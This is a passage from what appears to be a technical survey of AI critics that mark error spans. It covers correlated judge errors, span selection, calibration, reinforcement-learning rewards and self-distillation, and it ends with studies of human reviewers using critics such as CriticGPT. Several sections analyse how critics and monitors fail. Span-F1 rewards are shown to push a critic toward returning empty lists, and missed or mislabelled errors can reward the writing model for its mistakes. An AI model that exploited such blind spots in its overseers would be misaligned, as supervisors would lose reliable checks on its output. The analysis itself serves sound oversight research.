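Critics also share blind spots. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged about 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

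n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 9 and ρ = 0.39, the result is 2.18, and adding more judges at that correlation can never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges are worth 3.51 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Both studies cover verdicts on whole items, so the numbers for span critics may differ, but when several critics all flag nothing, that is probably weaker evidence than the formula (1 − q)^C suggests.

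### Errors that never become training examples

If every critic misses the error in a wrong solution, the averaged labels are all 0, and a detector trained on them would learn to treat the error as correct text. Min and colleagues therefore discard wrong solutions that no critic flagged. They also discard solutions in which no token has a combined score of at least 0.5. If GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and R1-Qwen3-8B all flag an error in every run and o4-mini never does, the error scores about 0.40, and they discard the solution unless another token in it scores at least 0.5.

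The filter keeps false "clean" examples out of the training data, but it also removes the errors that were hardest for the critics, so the detector can learn to catch such errors only by generalizing from easier ones. If the critics flag one error in a solution but overlook another, the solution still passes the filter, and the overlooked error keeps its label of 0.

### Choosing one list from many

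Some uses need a single list of spans, for example when a program has to correct each marked passage. Language models usually produce the list to which they assign the highest probability, or an approximation of it, but this list can be bad. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B gave a wrong annotation of a German translation about 3,000 times the probability it gave the human annotator's.

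Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead samples N lists from the model for the same text, compares each list with all N, and keeps the one with the highest average similarity. The samples stand in for the unknown human annotation.

Suppose a model samples five error lists for a 100-character text. Two lists are empty. The other three flag the same major error with slightly different boundaries, covering 10, 12 and 14 characters, and each longer span contains the shorter ones.

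| Candidate list | Average F1 | Average SoftF1 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty (two copies) | 0.40 | 0.932 |
| 10 characters | 0.55 | 0.951 |
| 12 characters | 0.57 | 0.947 |
| 14 characters | 0.55 | 0.937 |

Majority voting, which keeps the most frequent list, would return the empty one, because no two of the other lists match exactly. Minimum Bayes risk decoding keeps the error under either similarity measure. With F1, it chooses the 12-character mark. An empty list scores 0 against every non-empty list under F1, so it does nothing to discourage long or severe marks. SoftF1 subtracts a little for each character on which two lists differ, so the empty lists count against every additional character, and decoding chooses the shortest mark.

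Lyu and colleagues tested the method on human annotations from WMT's 2024 metrics task. The table gives their results for Llama-3.3-70B. "System ranking" measures how well the resulting scores reproduce the human ranking of translation systems.

| How the list is chosen | Samples | SoftF1 | F1 | System ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single greedy output | 1 | 0.922 | 0.475 | 0.820 |
| Most probable list | 256 | 0.919 | 0.531 | 0.823 |
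| Most frequent list | 256 | 0.922 | 0.534 | 0.831 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, F1 | 256 | 0.923 | 0.532 | 0.844 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, SoftF1 | 16 | 0.929 | 0.510 | 0.845 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, SoftF1 | 64 | 0.931 | 0.514 | 0.843 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, SoftF1 | 256 | 0.932 | 0.513 | 0.848 |
| Distilled model | 1 | 0.938 | 0.538 | 0.857 |

For this model, 16 samples give most of the improvement in SoftF1, and 1,024 samples raise the score only to 0.934. Lyu and colleagues conclude that plain F1 fails as an objective because of how it treats empty lists. The span counts support their explanation. Human annotators marked 24,500 errors, while the most probable lists contained 37,600. Choosing lists with F1 raised the count to 46,400, and choosing them with SoftF1 lowered it to 33,200.

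How well the F1 objective performs depends on the measure, however. With 256 samples, the SoftF1 objective gave the best SoftF1 for all four models in the study, but the F1 objective gave the best F1 for three of them, beating the most probable list by about 3 to 8 points. For Llama, the SoftF1 objective lowered F1 from 0.531 to 0.513. Each objective mostly improved the measure it optimized, so the gain in system ranking, which neither objective targets directly, is better evidence for the method.

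Generating 256 lists for every translation takes a lot of compute, so Lyu and colleagues trained the model to reproduce the full procedure's choices. For about 100,000 translations from earlier campaigns, they used the list with the highest average similarity as the preferred answer and the one with the lowest as the rejected answer. The distilled model writes one list in a single pass and does slightly better than the procedure on all three measures.

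The output is still a list of hard labels, and the method can only choose among the sampled lists. If half of the samples flag one error and the other half flag another, the method returns a list that flags only one of them. Averaging the same samples token by token would give both errors a score of 0.5. Neither approach can find an error that no sample flags.

Better selection could still help a lot. When Lyu and colleagues used the human annotation to pick the best of Llama's 256 candidates, F1 rose to 0.84. They caution that this figure is optimistic because the candidates were chosen to match a single annotator.

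### Cutting scores into spans

TokenHD turns token scores into spans by keeping the tokens that score above a threshold and joining neighbouring ones. In the pen problem, a threshold of 0.5 leaves two spans, "2.8" and "21.2", which are the two wrong numbers.

Lyu and colleagues show how much the confidence threshold matters in xCOMET, a translation evaluator that classifies each token and attaches a confidence to every span it marks. Without a threshold, it marked about 104,000 errors, over four times as many as the human annotators. The table shows the results of discarding spans below a minimum confidence. "Sentence ranking" measures agreement with the human ordering of individual translations.

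| Minimum confidence | F1 | SoftF1 | System ranking | Sentence ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 0.889 | 0.757 | 0.553 |
| 0.7 | 0.482 | 0.911 | 0.720 | 0.552 |
| 0.9 | 0.558 | 0.928 | 0.703 | 0.526 |
| 1.0 | 0.560 | 0.928 | 0.657 | 0.518 |

A threshold of 0.7 improved the span scores but worsened the system ranking. The ranking adds up penalties over many translations, so doubtful spans can probably help it even if most of them are wrong. The trade-off was less clear for the version of xCOMET that does not use a reference translation. At 0.7, its system ranking score rose from 0.688 to 0.720, while its sentence ranking score fell from 0.541 to 0.532.

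F1 is highest when xCOMET keeps only spans with full confidence, but this setting may not be the best at finding errors. Lyu and colleagues made about 820,000 additions to empty annotations and 570,000 to the others in their test of SoftF1, which suggests that more than half of the human annotations were empty. If so, a program that never flagged anything would have an average F1 above 0.5, close to the best values in both tables.

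*CORTEX*, by Furumai and colleagues, smooths raw token scores to turn scattered high scores into continuous spans. It assigns a weight to every possible sequence of 0 and 1 labels for the text's tokens. Each weight is a product of factors. A token with raw score s contributes s if its label is 1 and 1 − s if its label is 0, and each pair of neighbouring tokens contributes 0.993 if their labels agree and 0.007 if they differ. A token's smoothed score is the share of the total weight that comes from sequences that label it 1.

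If three tokens have raw scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, smoothing raises the middle one to 0.95. But smoothing lowers the scores of isolated errors. When the same formula is applied to the eleven detector scores in the pen problem, "2.8" falls from 0.93 to about 0.001 and "21.2" from 0.62 to about 0.002. The supervisor would then see no flag at any ordinary threshold, although the raw scores had located both errors.

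The setting suits the data that Furumai and colleagues used. On RAGTruth, smoothing raised average precision from 0.53 to 0.59 with Qwen3-8B as the analysing model. It also raised the average precision of SAPLMA, an earlier detector, from 0.39 to 0.49 with Llama-3.1-8B. On HalluRAG, a second dataset in which every token of a faulty sentence counts as wrong, it raised that of another detector, RAGLens, from 0.56 to 0.74 with Mistral-7B. Some of these gains come from matching the length of the annotated spans, so they may not carry over to mathematics, where a single wrong number can be the whole error.

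Smoothing can also merge separate errors with the correct text between them. To judge whole answers, Furumai and colleagues take the highest token score. Strong smoothing can distort that maximum, so they lower the agreement factor to 0.93. With this setting, the score for "2.8" would still fall to about 0.11.

### Whether the scores are calibrated

Averaging runs does not guarantee calibrated scores, because the average estimates how often the critic objects to a passage. A critic with a consistent misconception gives a correct passage a score of 1. Scores can also be far too low. *HalluScan* (2026) measured the calibration of several methods for detecting false answers, including self-consistency, which scores an answer by how well it agrees with other samples. Most self-consistency scores lay between 0.05 and 0.20, but 39% to 69% of the answers with those scores were false.

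Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.372. The best-calibrated method had an ECE of 0.083 after score correction, but its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance. Self-consistency ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.638.

Asking a model to state its confidence gives a score in a single run, but the answers often cover a narrow range. In *K-Bench* (2026), three models judged the work of AI agents on scientific requests. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most confident, with an average of 0.92, while Grok 4.5 averaged 0.86 and Qwen3.8-Max averaged 0.83. The judges stated a confidence below 0.7 in just 1.5% of the 4,806 assessments, so a supervisor who reviewed only those would check very little of the judges' work. The judges may have been right as often as their confidence implied, so these figures do not show overconfidence.

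Son and colleagues found that confidence estimates for six models on SPOT were mostly very low. They compared these estimates with the share of known errors that the models found in four runs. That share measures coverage, so the comparison does not show whether a flag with a confidence of 0.2 is right 20% of the time.

Scores can also come from the probability that the writing model assigned to each token. This measures how expected a word was, and a correct word can be unexpected because several synonyms would have fitted. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) compared these probabilities with a trained token detector on image descriptions into which GPT-4 had inserted errors, such as objects that were not in the picture. The table gives ECE in percent on image captions, separately for wrong and correct tokens. Temperature scaling corrects a model's scores by making them all more or less extreme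 by a single factor.

| Source of scores | Wrong tokens | Correct tokens |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL's token probabilities | 46.47 | 64.86 |
| InternVL, temperature scaling | 16.51 | 31.63 |
| Detector, false objects | 21.61 | 0.14 |
| Detector, false objects, temperature scaling | 17.03 | 0.45 |
| Detector, false attributes | 31.30 | 0.11 |

The detector's scores were far closer to the truth than InternVL's probabilities on correct tokens, but on wrong tokens the two had about the same error after temperature scaling of InternVL's probabilities. Splitting the tokens by their true label also changes what ECE means, because even a perfectly calibrated detector would show a 30-point gap on the wrong tokens it scores at 0.7.

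The split is still useful because errors are rare. False objects make up only about 1% of the caption tokens, so the detector's ECE over all tokens would be at most about 0.4%. That low figure would hide the much larger gap on the tokens a supervisor cares about. The detector was trained on errors inserted in the same way as those in the test, so its calibration on natural errors may be worse.

The detector in *SpanCalib-VLM* has a confidence output, trained with squared error to predict the share of annotators who marked each token. On the English validation set, its scores had a correlation of 0.369 with those shares, compared with 0.285 for a model that writes out the spans. The paper refers to this correlation as calibration, but multiplying every score by 0.1 would not change it. The result shows that the detector's scores follow annotator agreement more closely than the other model's,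 but not that they match any frequency.

The full system combines the two models by multiplying the detector's score for each character by 0.55 and adding 0.45 if the character is inside a span that the other model wrote. This raised the correlation to 0.413 and improved the overlap with the annotators' spans, but the result is hard to read as a probability. A character that the detector scores at 0.1 gets 0.505 if it is inside a written span, while one scored at 0.8 gets only 0.44 if it is outside.

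The combination weights and the threshold came from the same validation set as these results. On the official English test set, the correlation fell from 0.413 to 0.321 and the average IoU from 0.391 to 0.255. A supervisor who sets a threshold on one collection of texts should therefore recheck it on labelled examples of the texts the critic will be used on.

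## Training experiments: spans as a learning signal

A training procedure can reward a critic for marking the right passages, or it can use the critic's marks to train the model that wrote the text. An error that the critic misses on every attempt provides no learning signal for the critic. If the marks are used to train the writing model, an error the critic misses may go uncorrected, and under some rules the model is even rewarded for it.

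### Rewarding a critic for its spans

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. For each text, the critic makes a group of attempts, say eight lists of error spans, and a program gives each list a reward R by comparing it with human marks. The advantage of an attempt is

A = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

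Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in an attempt has the same advantage. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the critic.

The obvious reward is F1 between the critic's marks and the human ones, set to 1 when both lists are empty. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule. An empty list gets the full reward on a clean text, while even the best mark on a faulty text usually loses some reward because its boundaries don't exactly match the human ones. Suppose a critic gives a text a probability p of containing an error, and its expected F1 is m if it flags an error that exists. The expected reward is p × m for flagging and 1 − p for an empty list, so flagging is better only if p is greater than 1 / (1 + m). If m is 0.5, the critic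 does best by returning an empty list unless p is above two-thirds.

GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which weakens this effect but does not remove it. If half of the attempts on a clean text are empty lists, each empty list gets an advantage of +1 and each of the others gets −1. On a faulty text, a group might contain four empty lists and four lists with F1 scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The empty lists and the list that flagged the wrong passage then each get −0.60. The list that scored 0.1 gets −0.28, although it found part of the error. Clean texts therefore always push the critic toward empty lists, while faulty texts push it toward flagging only when an attempt scores above the group's average.

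Su and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to span marking in 2025 with a system called RL4HS. According to Dong and colleagues, using span F1 directly as the reward created an imbalance, which RL4HS countered with Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO). CAPO rescales the advantages by class, so clean and faulty texts can have unequal influence.

Dong and colleagues compared the methods on RAGTruth's human-marked responses, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The last column of the table gives the share of faulty responses that the model recognized as faulty, so the rest should be responses whose faults it missed entirely.

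| Training | Span precision | Span recall | Span F1 | Faulty responses recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 57.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 86.0 |
| GRPO | 66.4 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 80.5 |
| CAPO | 62.2 | 58.7 | 60.4 | 84.8 |
| SOPO | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 | 81.9 |

GRPO had higher precision and lower recall than training on worked examples, as one would expect if the reward favours empty lists. It missed 19.5% of the faulty responses entirely, compared with 14.0% for training on worked examples. CAPO lowered this to 15.2% but was less precise, and its F1 was almost the same as GRPO's (59.8 and 59.5, averaged over ten test runs). The class-aware correction thus mostly traded more false alarms for fewer misses, which still helps a supervisor who worries more about misses.

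RL4HS's models scored an F1 of 56.9 with 7 billion parameters and 58.3 with 14 billion. These figures are recalculated because Su and colleagues had averaged F1 over three tasks and tested on slightly fewer questions. The larger version of LettuceDetect, the small token classifier, reached 58.9 without reinforcement learning.

### Errors that every attempt misses

Dong and colleagues argue that a single reward is too coarse for span marking, because it has to cover boundaries, completeness and factual judgment at once. Suppose that in the pen problem the annotators mark only "2.8" and the critic marks "Ten percent of 24 is 2.8". The critic has found the error, but its F1 is 0.22 because only 3 of its 24 characters match. F1 would also be 0.22 if the annotators had marked the whole statement and the critic only the number, so the reward doesn't indicate whether the critic marked too much or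 too little.

They also complain about hard examples. If each attempt has a 5% chance of touching the error, all eight attempts score zero 66% of the time, and the group provides no gradient. Groups of 64 would reduce this to about 4%, but on easy texts they would add many more attempts that all succeed and so also provide no gradient.

SOPO (Socratic Guided Policy Optimization) gives the critic hints during training. If an attempt scores below 0.6, a larger teacher model may respond. The teacher has the correct spans but must not reveal them. Its response identifies which reasoning step went wrong and why, and includes a leading question. The critic then tries again, for up to six turns. The reward is the average F1 over the turns, reduced by 20% of its value for each extra turn. The critic works without the teacher at test time.

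Suppose all eight first attempts score zero, and two of them reach 0.8 after a hint. Each of these two averages 0.4 over its two turns, which the penalty reduces to 0.32. If the other six never find the error, their rewards stay at zero, so rewards now differ within the group and provide a gradient. Averaging over the turns also stops the critic from returning an empty first list just to get a hint.

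SOPO reached an average F1 of 63.3 over ten test runs, nearly four points above GRPO. But its reward is still a single number based on F1, and the hints change the attempts that receive it. The result therefore supports the complaint about missing gradients more than the complaint about a single reward. SOPO also missed 18.1% of the faulty responses entirely, more than the model trained only on worked examples did.

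When the teacher's hints explained the faulty step but asked no question, F1 was 59.5, slightly below GRPO without a teacher. Questions alone gave 62.3. For short faulty phrases, however, adding the explanation to the questions raised F1 from 0.40 to 0.56, compared with 0.31 for GRPO. Dong and colleagues repeated the tests but not the training, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

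### Penalties for the writer

*Text2Grad*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses a critic to train the model that wrote the text. The critic writes a comment and then lists good and poor spans. Each token in a good span gets a reward of +1, each token in a poor span gets −1, and every other token gets 0. An error that the critic overlooks therefore gets the same reward as neutral text.

Training also passes rewards backward, since an early token influences everything after it. Leaving out the correction for expected reward, the advantage of token t is

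A(t) = δ(t) + 0.95 δ(t+1) + 0.95² δ(t+2) + …

where δ is the reward of each token and 0.95 is a typical discount. In the pen problem, suppose the critic flags "21.2" as poor and misses "2.8", four tokens earlier. The missed number still gets an advantage of −0.81. But the harmless word "Ten", nine tokens before the flag, gets −0.63, so the penalty is poorly aimed.

A critic that marks the wrong passage as good does more damage. Subtracting 2.8 from 24 gives 21.2, so a critic that missed the first mistake could mark "The price is 21.2 dollars" as a good span. Its five tokens would each get +1, which would give the earlier "2.8" an advantage of +4.3. Training would then make the original mistake more likely.

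Wang and colleagues trained their critic on marks by GPT-4o and measured how well it reproduced them. Its recall on poor tokens was 71% for code, 43% for summaries and 22% for answers to general questions. They argue that precision matters more than recall for training, because a reward with the wrong sign pushes the model being trained in the wrong direction, while a miss only makes the updates sparser.

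Their results on code fit this argument. Without step-by-step reasoning in the annotations, the critic found more of the poor tokens (78%, up from 71%) but with lower precision (75%, down from 84%). The writer trained on its marks passed 59.2% of the programming tests on average, compared with 61.1% for the original model and 66.1% for a writer trained with the more precise critic. Removing the reasoning may also have changed the critic in other ways.

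The argument is weaker if the critic's misses are not random. If the critic regularly misses one kind of error, the writer gets no direct penalty for it, however long training lasts.

### Fewer marks against marks everywhere

Wang and colleagues also compared span rewards with dense rewards, for which the annotating model judged individual tokens throughout the text. The table shows the results on summaries of Reddit posts. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary matches one that a person wrote. *Text2Grad* builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning method.

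| Reward | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.195 |
| One score for the whole summary, PPO | 0.262 |
| Dense token labels | 0.196 |
| Spans, with most weight on nouns and verbs | 0.237 |
| Spans, with most weight on the first tokens | 0.253 |
| Spans from human feedback, equal weights | 0.286 |
| Spans from GPT-4o with reasoning, equal weights | 0.291 |

Training on dense labels barely improved on the starting model and did much worse than training on a single score. The dense labels covered about 70% of the tokens, mostly verbs and function words, while the spans covered about 30%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the additional labels were noise. A word like "of" is rarely good or bad by itself, but dense labeling requires a judgment on it anyway.

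Putting more weight on the start of each span also hurt. Snel and Oh had found that the first token of a false passage is the easiest to detect, but this does not make it the best token to penalize.

The comparison is weak evidence about detectors such as TokenHD, because its dense labels were separate verdicts of good or bad, whereas a trained detector gives low scores to most tokens and high scores to a few. Nobody in this study trained a writer on such graded scores.

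### A mask that begins at the first error

Self-distillation replaces rewards with a comparison of probabilities. A model writes a solution as the student. The same model then processes that solution as the teacher, with additional information in its prompt, and computes next-token probabilities at every position. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

In an earlier version called SDPO, the additional information is a complete correct solution. In *Beyond Imitation*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured where this teacher differs from the student. They took wrong solutions to science questions and had Claude Opus 5 identify the first wrong sentence in each. They then used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. On average, the teacher and student differed more in the sound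 reasoning before the error than in the wrong sentence. The average divergence per token was 0.98 before the error and 0.89 in the wrong sentence for biology, 0.91 and 0.76 for physics, and 0.91 and 0.85 for materials science.

The paper's own method, Reflective On-Policy Self-Distillation (ROSD), adds a critic, which is also the same model. The critic compares a wrong solution with the shortest correct one from the same group, explains how to repair the wrong one, and quotes its first wrong sentence. This explanation replaces the full solution in the teacher's prompt. A mask then excludes everything before the quoted sentence from the training loss.

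A wrong quotation moves the mask. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens and its first error begins at token 41.

| What the critic quotes | Tokens that count in training |
|---|---|
| The sentence with the first error | 41 to 100 |
| A later error that begins at token 71 | 71 to 100 |
| A sound sentence that begins at token 11 | 11 to 100 |
| Text that does not occur in the solution | 1 to 100 |

In the second row, the mask protects the real first error as if it were correct. The fallback in the last row is deliberate. When ROSD cannot find the quotation, it uses the whole response, whereas TokenHD's conversion leaves the solution unflagged. ROSD can assume the opposite because a check of the final answer has already shown that the solution is wrong.

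Removing the mask amounts to using the fallback every time, so an ablation without the mask shows roughly how much the fallback lowers accuracy. The table gives average accuracy in percent over four sciences and a tool-use task.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSD | 72.8 | 73.5 | 53.4 |
| ROSD without the mask | 69.7 | 72.3 | 52.3 |
| ROSD without the explanation | 67.6 | 70.5 | 51.0 |
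| SDPO | 67.0 | 72.5 | 50.3 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 72.0 | 52.7 |

The mask adds between 1.1 and 3.1 points. Replacing the explanation with a complete correct solution lowers scores by more, between 2.4 and 5.3 points, even though the mask stays in place. The test sets have only 50 to 210 questions each, so small differences are uncertain. ROSD's advantage over GRPO did not carry over to other subjects. When Zhao and colleagues trained the two Qwen models on one subject and tested them on the others, GRPO had the higher average in all ten comparisons.

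### A teacher that scores and a critic that writes

In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher's probabilities reveal the errors in a solution. The student models were Qwen3-1.7B and two Olmo-3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The tasks were difficult mathematics problems and Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each islander always lies or always tells the truth. One model flagged the errors in the students' wrong solutions, and a flag counted only if both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted it.

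Maniparambil and colleagues used the student as its own teacher by putting a correct solution in its prompt. They computed two signals for each token. The localization signal is the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities with and without the correct solution, so it should rise at an error. The correction signal is the change in the log probability of the student's token, so it should fall at an error. To remove the effect of having any solution in the prompt, they subtracted the signals they got with a solution to a different problem.

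They then compared the 20 tokens after the first error with similar stretches after sound sentences in the same solution. The result is in standard deviations, and a signal unaffected by errors should average zero. The table shows the result for the smallest and largest students, first on the puzzles, then on the easier mathematics problems, then on the harder ones.

| Added to the teacher's prompt | Localization | Correction |
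|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B: correct solution | −0.17 / 0.14 / 0.07 | 0.11 / −0.14 / 0.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B: critique by GPT-5.2 | 0.75 / 0.99 / 0.78 | −0.62 / −0.90 / −0.54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B: its own critique | 0.16 / 0.25 / 0.18 | −0.07 / −0.14 / −0.07 |
| Olmo-3-32B: correct solution | 0.09 / 0.21 / 0.15 | −0.41 / −0.09 / −0.06 |
| Olmo-3-32B: critique by GPT-5.2 | 0.76 / 0.96 / 1.20 | −0.43 / −0.50 / −0.62 |
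| Olmo-3-32B: its own critique | 0.47 / 0.54 / 0.40 | −0.01 / −0.39 / −0.42 |

The teacher barely responded to the errors when it was given only the correct solution. On the harder mathematics problems, Qwen even gave the student's wrong continuation a higher probability. The main exception was Olmo-3-32B's correction signal on the puzzles, but its localization signal there was close to zero. Using Qwen3-8B as the teacher for Qwen3-1.7B's solutions made no clear difference. The signals, averaged over a whole solution, also didn't distinguish right from wrong solutions to the same problem.

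When a critique by GPT-5.2 replaced the solution, both signals responded in every setting. GPT-5.2 had seen the same correct solution as the teacher, so Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the teacher fell short because it did not search for the mistake. That search requires comparing the two solutions step by step, which a model does not do when it computes the probability of the next token. But GPT-5.2 is also a much stronger model, so the students' own critiques are a fairer comparison. These helped Olmo-3-32B on localization, but Qwen3-1.7B's correction signal on mathematics was too weak to distinguish from zero.

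The critique also changed the teacher's next-word predictions. The most likely next word became a marker of reconsideration, such as "Wait" or "But", at 23.9% of the tokens examined after errors in puzzle solutions, compared with 7.7% after sound sentences. With the correct solution in the prompt, the share was 4.9% after both errors and sound sentences.

#### How often the critics found the error

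The critics had to quote each error and give a reason. The next table shows the share of Qwen3-1.7B's wrong solutions in which at least one quotation came within five sentences of an accepted error.

| Critic | Puzzles | Easier mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 22% | 27% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 18% | 21% |

GPT-5.2 was told that each solution was wrong, had a correct one to compare it with, and could name up to five places. It still missed the error in a third or more of the solutions. A critic without this help should find fewer errors. The prompt may have lowered the detection rates by asking both for every plausible location and for only those errors the critic was certain about.

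Chance explains part of the smaller critics' results. The solutions have about 500 sentences, so five quotations placed at random would come that close to a single error about 10% of the time, and more often if there are several errors. Only 64% to 77% of Qwen3-1.7B's quotations appeared in the solution, and in one case it quoted a line from its own prompt.

#### Quotation and reason

Maniparambil and colleagues then removed either the reasons or the quotations from GPT-5.2's critiques. Values are again given for puzzles, easier mathematics and harder mathematics, in that order.

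| Teacher and critique | Localization | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation and reason | 0.75 / 0.99 / 0.78 | −0.62 / −0.90 / −0.54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation only | 0.71 / 0.94 / 0.69 | −0.16 / −0.39 / −0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reason only | 0.48 / 0.75 / 0.61 | −0.47 / −0.58 / −0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation and reason | 1.20 / 1.09 / 0.91 | −0.79 / −0.96 / −0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation only | 0.82 / 1.17 / 0.90 | 0.21 / −0.22 / 0.03 |

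The quotation mostly helps the teacher locate the error, and the reason mostly helps it make the correction. A bare error span corresponds to the quotation alone. Given only the quotation, the larger teacher reacted strongly at the right place but had almost no tendency to move away from the mistake, except a weak one on the easier mathematics. The two roles were less distinct for the smaller teacher. The reason alone preserved about two thirds or more of its localization signal, because a reason often mentions what it is about.

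#### Use in training, and limits

Training experiments gave the method some support. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct trained on 320 puzzles with 4 to 8 islanders each and was tested on puzzles with 9 to 11. GRPO alone reached 50.9% accuracy. Adding the correction signal in the sentence the critic quoted and the next 50 tokens raised this by 5.5 points. A stronger baseline that already used correct solutions reached 56.7%, and adding critiques by GPT-5-mini raised it to 60.6%. With the student's own critiques it reached 59.3%, so a critic that finds few errors can still help training.

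Critiques may matter most when every attempt fails, because GRPO then has no gradient. The larger experiment used critiques only in groups with at least one correct solution, so it did not test this. A smaller experiment used four puzzles that the student had not solved in 64 attempts. GRPO solved one by chance, and the version with critiques solved two of the other three, but each version ran only once.

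Maniparambil and colleagues also tested critiques without training. Olmo-3-32B resumed its own wrong solutions from the sentence its critique had flagged, with the critique in view. On 19 problems it had not solved in eight attempts, it succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 4.3% when it restarted from a fixed point with only a cue to correct itself. The two conditions differ in both starting point and prompt, so either could explain the gain.

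All of these critiques were written with access to a correct solution, so the study does not show that a model can correct itself unaided. The training runs were also short, at most 100 steps. Models supplied the error labels, but a check on human labels from *PROCESSBENCH* gave similar results. In that check, the localization signal for two Qwen models was 1.25 and 0.80 with a critique, compared with 0.18 and 0.27 with a correct solution. The correction signal was clear for only one of the two models until the researchers excluded the tokens quoted in the critique.

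### Token signals that do find errors

*Self-Distillation Zero*, by He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), seems to contradict this result. Its teacher, called the reviser, receives the student's complete attempt and a sentence stating whether the attempt was right, but never a correct solution. He, Kaur and colleagues report that on wrong attempts, most of the difference between reviser and student falls on a small share of the tokens, while on right attempts it is spread more evenly.

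He and colleagues established this by sorting the tokens of 200 responses by the size of the difference. Sorting shows how concentrated the signal is, but not whether the tokens at the top are the errors. As evidence that they are, the paper gives one example, in which the tokens of a faulty symmetry argument stand out. Maniparambil and colleagues tested location much more strictly by measuring the signal at labelled errors in hundreds of solutions.

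The models also differed in training. He and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on about 6,000 of its own successful revisions. This step alone raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 49.8 to 57.6, and self-distillation then raised it to 60.3. Self-distillation without the revision training produced only marginal gains. A related method, in which an untrained teacher sees a good solution, reached 51.2, consistent with the weak signal that Maniparambil and colleagues found.

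Detectors such as TokenHD are a third case, since they locate errors well without writing anything. The table sets the three side by side.

| | Teacher of Maniparambil and colleagues | Reviser of He and colleagues | Detector of Min and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for the task | None | Successful revisions | Token labels from critics |
| Information in view | A correct solution and the text so far | The whole attempt and whether it is right | The problem and the solution |
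| Evidence of location | Labelled errors | Concentration of the signal and one example | Labelled errors |

Maniparambil and colleagues accept that a trained classifier can locate mistakes without writing a critique. Their claim is only about the probabilities of a teacher without that training. In TokenHD, the critics had already searched for mistakes when they marked the training solutions. It is still unclear whether the reviser has learned something similar. Making the same comparison between its signal at labelled errors and at sound sentences would help answer that.

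### How much location alone adds

Even accurate marks may not help a model correct its own output much. In a self-correction test of TokenHD by Min and colleagues, the reported success rate was 16.9% without hints, 19.9% with the spans the detector marked, and 20.3% with the true error spans. The true spans therefore added only 3.4 points, 0.4 more than the detector's spans.

This fits the ablation of quotation and reason, as well as the results of ROSD, where the explanation helped more than the mask. A model that miscalculated a discount by accident can fix the error once it knows where to look, but a model that misunderstood the rule will probably repeat it. Maniparambil and colleagues cite a more favourable earlier result from Tyen and colleagues (2024), who found that language models could correct their reasoning errors when told the location, though they could not find the errors themselves.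 How much a bare span helps probably depends on whether accidental slips or misunderstandings are more common.

Asking the critic to also give a reason adds little training time. In the puzzle experiment, the student's own critiques averaged 175 tokens and took about 6% of the training time to produce. With GPT-5-mini as the critic, critiques took about a fifth of the training time, mostly spent waiting for its answers.

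## Studies of human reviewers and of critics in use

Human supervisors can catch errors that the critic misses, because they can read the output too. Whether they do depends on how they respond to flags and how carefully they read unflagged text.

### Written critiques as assistance

The early experiments came from OpenAI and used critics that write comments. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to write as many criticisms of a summary as they could. A model had written some of the summaries and people had written the rest, including a set with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Some labellers worked alone. Others also saw up to eight critiques by a model, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt any with a click.

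Labellers with this help found about 50% more flaws and took little extra time. They found the deliberate flaw in 45% of cases, compared with 27% for labellers who worked alone. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted ones. Because the assisted labellers wrote more criticisms, the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the number of invalid ones must have risen too, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

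The task was not hard for people. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) says that a person can judge such a summary in about ten minutes. The experiment also could not show how people react to an empty report, because the model had to write a critique even when a summary was perfect.

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues moved to a harder task with CriticGPT, a critic for Python code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each review, some writing from scratch and others starting from the critic's comments. The critic alone caught many more of the planted bugs than the unaided contractors did.

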